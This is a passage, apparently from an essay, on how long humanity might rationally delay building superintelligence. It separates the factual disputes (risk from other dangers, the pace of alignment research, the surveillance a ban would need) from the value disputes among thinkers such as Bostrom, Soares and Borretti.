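| Everyone who might ever live | Other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year | About 22 years |
| Everyone who might ever live | There are no other dangers, and the future lasts a billion years | About 150 years |

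The top two rows differ from the bottom two mainly in values, which no experiment could settle, while the rows within each pair differ on matters of fact. Demographers can measure death rates much better than anyone can measure the risk from other dangers, and that risk changes the answer by more than a century. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

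Several other disputes are factual, including how fast alignment research can go without an AGI to study, how much medicine could achieve with narrower AI, and how soon a prohibition would require surveillance of private homes. How much privacy to give up for safety is a question of values, and so is how to weigh the interests of the old and the sick, who on Bostrom's assumptions should generally prefer an early launch, against those of the young, who can wait longer.

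Soares and Borretti disagree about whether a state would go on protecting citizens whose work it did not need, and about how much would be lost by never building a superintelligence. The first question is factual, though nobody can test it on the scale that matters. The second depends partly on values. Borretti mocks the ambition to fill the universe with happy minds, and someone who does not share that ambition gives up much less by never building a superintelligence.
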